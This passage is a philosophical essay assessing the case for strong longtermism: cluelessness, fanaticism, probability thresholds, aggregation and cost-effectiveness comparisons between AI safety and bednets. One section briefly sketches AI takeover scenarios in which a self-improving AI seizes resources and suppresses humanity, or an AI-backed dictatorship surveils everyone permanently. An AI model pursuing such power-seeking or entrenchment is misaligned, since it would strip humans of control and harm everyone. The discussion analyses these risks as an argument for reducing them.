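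Anthony DiGiovanni's *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025) belongs to a series of essays that develops this objection. DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026) restates the argument in three premises:

1. Concern for the overall good justifies preferring A to B only if we have reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
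2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason.
3. Our understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is too coarse in this way.

It follows that concern for the overall good never justifies preferring one action to another. DiGiovanni thinks other values, such as honesty and compassion, still matter and can guide us.

MacAskill and the AI researcher Nate Soares have each suggested that the effects we are unaware of cancel out, since we do not know which way they point. DiGiovanni replies that we cannot treat these effects as balanced, because discovering a new consideration should change our view of those still undiscovered. But that alone does not make it wrong to treat them as balanced now. Someone with a coin of unknown bias can reasonably give heads a 50% chance, even though the first toss will change that figure. DiGiovanni's stronger point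 is that our evidence about unknown effects conflicts, and nothing justifies treating it as evenly balanced.

Another objection is that the argument proves too much. We cannot list every possible consequence of eating a sandwich either, but we are not clueless about whether to eat one. DiGiovanni replies that in everyday life we understand the mechanisms involved and have a long record of success. Attempts to improve the whole future have no such record, and people making them have repeatedly found considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions. This difference is real, but how much understanding we need to avoid cluelessness is still debatable.

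The EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* in August 2026 invited replies to DiGiovanni and came with an essay competition. Aldred (2026) reports in *Results: cluelessness critiques competition* that the competition drew 76 essays, but that the judges, including Mogensen and DiGiovanni, said their minds had not significantly changed.

One of the winning essays argues that even clueless people can rule some options out. Suppose the representor contains two probability functions. Option A has an expected value of 10 on the first and −10 on the second, B has −10 and 10, and C has −1 on both. The maximality rule permits C, because neither A nor B beats it on both functions. But tossing a coin to choose between A and B has an expected value of 0 on both, so it is better than C. This example is a good reply to the claim that no preference is ever justified, but it doesn't help anyone choose between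 A and B, which is the kind of choice faced by someone who thinks AI safety work might backfire.

Magnus Vinding's prize-winning essay proposes degrees of preference. Suppose the reasonable estimates for a project run from −20 to 180 lives per $100. Dividing the midpoint, 80, by half the width of the range, 100, gives 0.8, the degree to which the project is preferable to doing nothing. If the range is −90 to 110, the degree is only 0.1. The maximality rule treats the two cases alike, which seems a mistake. One judge objected that the ends of such ranges are too vague to calculate even a degree.

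A third approach, called bracketing, sets aside the consequences we are clueless about and bases decisions on the rest. DiGiovanni thinks this would arguably favour near-term causes, so it would make altruism practical again but weaken the case for strong longtermism. Bracketing may not lead to clear conclusions either, because, as one judge pointed out, a donation for bednets seems to help some people in the far future and harm others.

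### A thousand lives or a tiny chance of a quintillion

Fanaticism is a problem even for someone with precise and well-founded probabilities. Suppose you can either save a thousand lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as the safe option, but it will almost certainly fail, and then the thousand people die and no one is saved. Greaves and MacAskill agree that it seems at least permissible to save the thousand, and they think one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail is that the correct decision theory permits this choice.

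Such a theory has a price, as Beckstead and Thomas (2024) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life, who then receives a series of offers:

1. The first offer is to swap the ticket for one that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. This looks like an excellent trade.
2. Each later offer multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. If the first trade was worth making, the others seem to be too.
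3. After 50,000 trades the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10^21.
4. If each ticket is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive. On a reckless theory, the last ticket is better than the first. On a timid theory, at least one trade in the chain is not an improvement, so a person is sometimes allowed to turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. On a non-transitive theory, every trade is an improvement, but the last ticket is not better than the first.

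A simple way to be timid is to put a ceiling on value. For example, let the value of a world with x good lives be x/(x + 1,000,000), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. If nobody else exists, saving a thousand people for certain is worth about 0.001, while the one-in-a-trillion gamble is worth at most 10^−12. Saving the thousand is therefore better, which is the answer most people want. But saving a billion people for certain is worth slightly more than 0.999, so it beats a 99.9% chance of saving any number of people.

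The ceiling also makes our choices depend on people we cannot affect. Suppose we can either save a thousand people or take a one-in-100,000 chance of saving an unlimited number. If nobody else exists, saving the thousand is about 100 times better. If a billion people are living good lives in a distant galaxy, the gamble is about ten times better than saving the thousand. It is hard to believe that our choice should depend on whether those distant people exist.

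Hayden Wilkinson defended fanaticism with arguments of this kind in a 2022 paper, *In Defense of Fanaticism*. He added that people who reject fanaticism may have to make judgements they know they would reverse if they learned more about distant or ancient events, whatever they learned. These are serious problems for rejecting fanaticism. But it is also hard to believe that one should accept the last ticket, so the arguments show that every position has problems, not that fanaticism is clearly right.

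### Ignoring tiny probabilities

In 2019, Bradley Monton defended another way to avoid fanaticism, which is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero and otherwise maximise expected value. This leaves most ordinary decisions unchanged and puts no ceiling on the value of lives. It also explains why we need not hand our money to a stranger who promises a reward in return, however large the reward.

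The choice of threshold matters a great deal. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, while Monton suggested about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Under Buffon's threshold, even a government could ignore a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, but Monton's would affect hardly any charitable project.

Any threshold also leads to inconsistent plans. Suppose someone ignores probabilities below 1 in a million. They have a 1-in-1,000 chance of reaching a choice between a small certain benefit and a 1-in-10,000 chance of an enormous one. If they reach the choice, they will take the gamble, because 1 in 10,000 is above their threshold. But beforehand, the chance of winning is 1 in 10 million, which they ignore. They would therefore pay in advance to prevent themselves from taking a gamble they will later think correct.

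It also matters which probabilities we ignore. If spending $1 billion cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.099%, the reduction is tiny even though the risk itself is not. Someone who ignores only very unlikely states of the world would still count the benefit, but someone who ignores very unlikely effects of their own actions might not.

Ignoring unlikely scenarios can also shrink the expected future. This matters because Tarsney found that the case for longtermism may rest on small credences. If someone ignores probabilities below one in a million, and their estimate of 10^18 future beings rests on a one-in-a-billion chance of space settlement, they would drop to the restricted estimate, on which only AI safety still beats bednets. The main estimate can survive this threshold, because a one-in-a-thousand credence is enough to support it.

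### Society's chances and a donor's

Greaves and MacAskill also argue that the probabilities are not tiny for society as a whole. They estimate that spending $1 billion carefully has at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. The chance of dying on a 35-mile cycle ride or a 500-mile drive is much smaller, about one in a million, yet nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt.

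Everyday precautions such as helmets and seat belts show that a chance of 1 in 100,000 can be worth acting on, but they cost very little. Spending $1 billion on AI safety means not spending it on bednets, which would save about 250,000 lives. The comparison makes the probability seem reasonable, but it doesn't show that the probability justifies giving up that many lives.

For individuals the probabilities are far smaller. If the effect is proportional to the money spent, a donor who gives $10,000 provides 1/100,000 of the $1 billion and has a one-in-ten-billion chance of averting the catastrophe. (The 2021 paper gives this figure for a $10 billion programme, but the chance would then be one in a hundred billion.) Greaves and MacAskill struggle to find an everyday precaution that depends on such a small probability. Their closest example is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which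 lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, though they doubt that people wear seat belts for this reason. They suspect that our intuitions about very small probabilities are unreliable, and tentatively conclude that fanaticism does not defeat their argument.

There is another reason not to treat donors and society differently. If 100,000 people give $10,000 each, they raise the whole $1 billion and together have a 1-in-100,000 chance of success, but each gift adds only a one-in-ten-billion chance. If each person ignores probabilities below one in a billion, none of them will give, even if they would all want a government to fund the same work. A donor can avoid this by treating the gift as a share in a joint project. A donor who considers only the difference their own gift makes has to weigh the one-in-ten-billion chance against the two or three lives that $10,000 of bednets would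 save.

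## From value to duty, and where AI risk ranks

An option can have the highest expected value without anyone being obliged to choose it. Most people think that we may keep some of our money even if giving it away would do more good, and that producing slightly more good doesn't always justify harming someone. Deontic strong longtermism (DSL) therefore needs its own argument. It turns the two clauses of ASL into duties. When we face one of today's most important decisions, we ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future and that does most of its good there. "Ought" here, like ex ante value, depends on the evidence available when we choose.

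### The stakes-sensitivity argument

Greaves and MacAskill get from ASL to DSL with two premises:

1. When the stakes are very high, no serious moral constraint stands in the way and the personal cost is comparatively minor, one ought to choose a near-best option.
2. Today's most important decisions are like that.

So one ought to choose a near-best option in those decisions. If ASL is true, every such option has the features that DSL requires.

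The first premise is modest, since someone can accept it and still believe that torture is always wrong, or that parents may always save their own child. Few people agree with Kant that one may not lie even to save a friend's life, and in wartime we expect people to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and even risk their lives. The second premise relies on the earlier calculations to show that the stakes are high, and Greaves and MacAskill claim this only for "at least" their main and low estimates. The rest of the premise is plausible for someone deciding where to give a fixed sum or which career to choose.

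Charlotte Unruh disputes the first premise in another chapter of the Oxford volume. She argues that the duty to help others leaves us free to choose whom we help, provided we help often enough, so working for the far future is one good choice among many. A forum post, *In Defense of Stakes Sensitivity*, replies with a case in which helping requires no sacrifice: a stranger is drowning, and your finger rests on a button that would send a robot lifeguard. Refusing to press it because your cause is music would be indecent. If a second button supported the arts and only one button would work, some people might let you choose the arts over saving one life, but hardly over preventing a genocide. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the amount of good at stake never affects what we ought to do. It is less helpful for choosing between AI safety and bednets, because people's lives depend on both.

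### Adding up small benefits

Philosophers disagree about whether many small benefits can outweigh one large one. On fully aggregative views, enough small benefits always can, while on non-aggregative views they never can. On partially aggregative views, they can only when the benefits are similar in size, so saving ten people from severe disability might outweigh saving one life, but curing any number of headaches would not.

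Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, argues that only fully aggregative views fit strong longtermism, and gives two cases:

- Lisa has $1 million that she must spend on medical treatment in the United States. She can save one person's life, or set up a foundation that will treat at least a million minor ailments over hundreds of years.
- Sarah can give $1 million to about a thousand very poor households, or to AI research with a tiny chance of greatly helping an enormous number of future people.

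Lisa's money is restricted, so the 2021 paper doesn't cover her choice. But Heikkinen thinks human survival may be like Lisa's foundation. Survival gives a vast number of people the benefit of existing, which is arguably smaller for each of them than the benefit of escaping extreme poverty.

Sarah's case depends on judging people's claims by their prospects rather than by how things turn out. Heikkinen defends this with an example adapted from Johann Frick. A million children will die without a vaccine. One vaccine would fail to protect 10,000 of them, but nobody knows which ones. Another would protect everyone except 10,000 children with a known gene, whom it would kill. The death toll is the same, yet the first vaccine seems clearly better because it leaves each child with only a 1% risk of dying. By the same reasoning, each future person has only a very weak claim on Sarah's money.

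Greaves and MacAskill reply that this objection would prove too much. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, or a citizen deciding whether to vote, could offer any other individual only a tiny expected benefit, but at least some such people have a duty to act. Heikkinen answers that partially aggregative views do not dismiss small benefits altogether. They imply that you should vote unless voting means leaving someone to die. Greaves and MacAskill admit in a footnote that none of their examples involves passing up a chance to save many identified people.

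Bednet donors do not know whom they will save either, but each potential recipient of a net still has a stronger claim than each person AI safety work would protect. If a net costs $5, $1 billion buys 200 million nets and saves 250,000 lives, so each net prevents about 1/800 of a death. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion of AI safety work lowers everyone's risk by 1 in 100,000, about 125 times less than a net does. For a $100 donation, the ratio is more than a billion, because 20 households still get the full benefit of a net while the reduction in AI risk shrinks for everyone. A partially aggregative view could therefore allow a government to fund AI safety but require a small donor to buy bednets.

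Heikkinen also accepts that benefits certain to reach a few people cannot take absolute priority, since we would then have to let any number of unidentified people die to save one identified person. He therefore stipulates that Sarah's AI donation is better in expected value, but not overwhelmingly so. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, AI safety is 4,000 times as good as bednets even on the restricted estimate, so the objection is weaker against their actual argument. Heikkinen thinks longtermists should argue for full aggregation instead of accommodating its critics.

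### Unborn and distant people

Our choices also affect who will be born. If a policy changes the identities of everyone alive in 300 years, nobody then can complain that a different policy would have been better for them. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, argues that this non-identity problem gives plausible grounds for resisting the step from value to duty where the aim is to improve the future. Greaves and MacAskill reply that governments clearly ought to act on climate change, even though climate policy also changes who is born and most of the expected damage will fall on people not yet born. That shows we have duties to people whose identities depend on what we do, but it doesn't settle whether those duties are strong enough to override saving lives now.

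Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, asks whether we should care as much about people in the far future as about our contemporaries. He doubts that family ties or friendship could justify caring much less, because we already owe a good deal to living strangers with whom we have no such ties. He offers two other reasons:

- **Authenticity.** It is inauthentic to promote something whose value we cannot appreciate, like a Zen teacher who privately finds meditation tedious. If people in a million years have kinds of art and friendship that we cannot imagine, we can care about their welfare only in the abstract.
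- **Meaning.** A mother who raises a child gains more meaning from the child's good life than the sperm donor does, because that life reflects her own character and care. Our connection to anyone in the far future is even more accidental than the donor's.

Both reasons assume that well-being consists at least partly of things like friendship and achievement. If only pleasure mattered, we could appreciate what is good for future people well enough. The reasons also assume that future lives will be very different from ours. Even a 1-in-10,000 chance that future lives will be similar to ours leaves an expected 100 lives per $100 of AI safety spending on the low estimate, though only 0.01 on the restricted estimate.

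Riedener recognizes that giving future people less weight would not block the argument, since their numbers could make up for a weight 100,000 times smaller. He therefore suggests that our contemporaries sometimes take priority regardless of numbers. This priority is most convincing for a person whose whole life would otherwise serve ends they cannot appreciate, and harder to apply to a government budget. Riedener rejects DSL, but he also thinks society should spend much more on the far future than it does, so he would agree with many of DSL's practical recommendations.

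### What the duty could demand

How much DSL would require depends on how fast the returns to spending fall. Greaves and Tarsney assume that the world spends about $1 billion a year on reducing existential risk, or 0.001% of its income, and that each doubling of this spending adds the same benefit. If the next dollar spent this way does 10 times as much good as giving it to someone in extreme poverty, the ideal budget is less than 1% of world income. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the ideal budget is about 71%, leaving around $3,600 per person per year for everything else. At the restricted estimate's ratio of 4,000, the ideal budget would be half of world income, if bednets and cash did equal good.

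Greaves and MacAskill reply that even if there is a limit to what morality can demand, society and most people in rich countries are nowhere near it. Their first premise also covers only comparatively minor sacrifices, so it could not support a duty to give up half of one's income. Greaves and Tarsney add that anyone who finds 71% too demanding should reject the duty to maximise value rather than the calculation. They also doubt that a society could keep prioritising risk reduction at the expense of healthcare and the arts, because burnout and backlash would be likely.

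Another worry is that enormous stakes could justify atrocities. Greaves and MacAskill say that the guillotine was not justified, even if the French Revolution led to liberal democracy. They argue that constraints against such acts are absolute or nearly so, and that there is almost always another way to achieve a similar long-term good, just as France could have become a democracy without the Terror.

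### Why the argument relies on AI

Greaves and MacAskill describe two ways in which artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in virtually every domain, could fix the course of the future:

- **Takeover.** A human-level AI designs better versions of itself until it is superintelligent. To achieve its goals it acquires resources and removes threats, which leads it to kill or permanently suppress humans.
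- **Entrenchment.** An authoritarian state develops superintelligence first and uses it to dominate the world. AI police and soldiers make rebellion impossible, and before dying the leader hands power to an AI with the same goals.

Either outcome could be a persistent state, because an AI ruler could monitor everyone, would not age and could copy itself.

Surveys of experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction in the coming century at 1–10%, and Greaves and MacAskill use 0.1% to be cautious. They estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of these catastrophes, which lowers the risk by 10^−5. Each $100 therefore lowers it by 10^−12, saving an expected trillion lives on the main estimate of future population, a million on the low one and 100 on the restricted one. AI safety matches bednets if there are 25 billion future lives to protect,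 while pandemic preparedness needs 1.4 × 10^14. The restricted estimate is 10^14, so if it is right, the case rests on AI.

Reducing AI risk can matter even on views in population ethics that give little weight to preventing extinction. On person-affecting views, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so extinction may be no great loss beyond the deaths it involves. But an AI ruler might well want a large population to work for it or to settle space. There would then be many future beings whether or not AI took over, and our actions would affect how well they live. Someone who expects the future to contain more misery than happiness has no reason to prevent extinction, but may still want to prevent a cruel regime from becoming permanent.

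This reply has limits. Some person-affecting views treat populations of different people as incomparable, although Greaves and MacAskill find those views implausible. The argument also depends on whether AIs can have lives that go well or badly, since they might make up most of the population after a takeover. Finally, the 0.1% includes catastrophes that kill everyone. If only a tenth of the catastrophes it covers would leave a large population with bad lives, someone indifferent to extinction should lower the restricted figure from 100 to about 10, which is still 400 times the figure for bednets.

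### Changing the inputs

The 1% and the $1 billion are judgements, and the argument assumes that few people work on the problem. Greaves and MacAskill noted that, as of 2020, the only major foundation focused on AI risk spent less than $30 million a year on it. They were unsure whether strong longtermism would remain true if the world spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects. If each doubling of total spending buys the same benefit, a hundredfold increase makes the next dollar a hundredth as effective.

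The risk estimate may need to change in the other direction. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment. Shulman and Thornley use this survey in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, but warn that answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly with the wording of the questions.

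| Lives per $100 of AI safety work | Main (10^24) | Low (10^18) | Restricted (10^14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% risk, as in the 2021 paper | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| 5% risk | 50 trillion | 50 million | 5,000 |
| 0.1% risk, 100 times the spending | 10 billion | 10,000 | 1 |
| 5% risk, 100 times the spending | 500 billion | 500,000 | 50 |

Every figure in the table is at least 40 times the bednet benchmark of 0.025, so more spending alone would not defeat the argument, but a short future could. Suppose extinction risk is a constant 20% a century, with 10^10 lives in each century that humanity survives. Avoiding catastrophe this century then adds only 4 × 10^10 expected lives in later centuries. Multiplying by 10^−12 gives 0.04 far-future lives per $100. BR fails because this is only 1.6 times the bednet figure, not many times.

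AI safety would still be the better choice here, because it also saves about 0.01 lives per $100 this century, for a total of 0.05. A 5% risk raises the far-future benefit to 2 lives, but also raises the near-future benefit to 0.5. AI safety is then the best near-future option too, and the ratio of far-future to near-future benefit is only 4. A higher AI risk cannot raise that ratio further while the expected future holds only four times as many lives as this century.

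This limit might not apply to an AI regime that lasted. Suppose a free civilisation would probably die out within a few centuries, but a dictatorship would survive for a million years and make its subjects miserable. Preventing the dictatorship would avoid a million years of suffering. If such regimes are as fragile as a free civilisation, preventing them loses this extra benefit.

### Whether AI comes first without strong longtermism

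An AI catastrophe could also kill people who are alive now. Using Toby Ord's estimates, Shulman and Thornley put the combined risk of global catastrophe from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war at 17% over a century, with AI contributing more than half. If the risk is constant, that is about 1.85% per decade. They count only events that kill at least 5 billion people, and the world has fewer than 9 billion, so these estimates give an average American about a 1% chance of dying in one over the next decade. That is ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

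Governments already pay to reduce such risks. US agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million. Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that, at that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's income per head. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), MacAskill similarly estimated that Americans would be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% risk of extinction. Even on Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, $1 billion of spending would lower the risk by 0.001%. That would save 3,400 of 340 million Americans in expectation, a benefit worth $34 billion.

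Shulman and Thornley think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is a better basis for public policy than longtermism, which could justify demanding extreme sacrifices from the present generation for minuscule reductions in risk. Voters would not accept such sacrifices, and Shulman and Thornley argue that cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as longtermist policy would. Longtermists could then persuade the public to pay for additional projects that mainly help later generations, such as refuges from which civilisation could recover.

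AI safety has to save lives at a much lower cost to be the best option for a donor who can save a life for $4,000 with bednets than to be worthwhile for a government that will pay $10 million. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.008 lives if the risk from AI is 0.1%, compared with 0.025 for bednets. The two are about equal at a risk of 0.3%, and at 5% AI safety saves 16 times as many lives. But a commenter on *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* guesses that returns after the first $1 billion are 10 to 100 times lower. At a 5% risk, $100 would then save between 0.004 and 0.04 lives, which could be more or less than bednets save. Whether such a donor should rank AI first without counting future generations therefore depends on how much good AI safety work others have already funded.

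Strong longtermism may also add little beyond the case for reducing a few risks. Greaves and Tarsney use the term "minimal longtermism" for the view that the standard argument supports, which is that philanthropists, some policymakers and people choosing careers should direct significantly more resources to dangers from new technology. Expansive longtermism holds that there are many other ways to improve the far future, that they determine the value of our options in nearly every decision, and that this would remain true even after a huge increase in spending. For example, a nutritious breakfast might make you more productive, which slightly raises economic growth, which might affect the next million years. Greaves and Tarsney find such reasoning suggestive but inconclusive. They note that if only the minimal version is true, it would be more informative to say that technological risks matter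 most.

MacAskill now argues for a broader aim than survival. In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series from Forethought, he suggests that humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century but may then achieve less than 10% of what it could. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* quotes his comparison, which takes these figures as exactly 80% and 10%. Removing the 20% risk of not surviving would gain 20% × 10% = 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making the future as good as possible if we survive would gain 80% × 90% = 72%, or 36 times as much. As in the entrenchment scenario, the danger is a long future that goes badly. But the comparison assumes that each problem is solved completely, and MacAskill accepts that it is much less clear how to make progress on the second. The two kinds of work would be equally good if a given sum solved a 36 times smaller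 share of the second problem than of the first.
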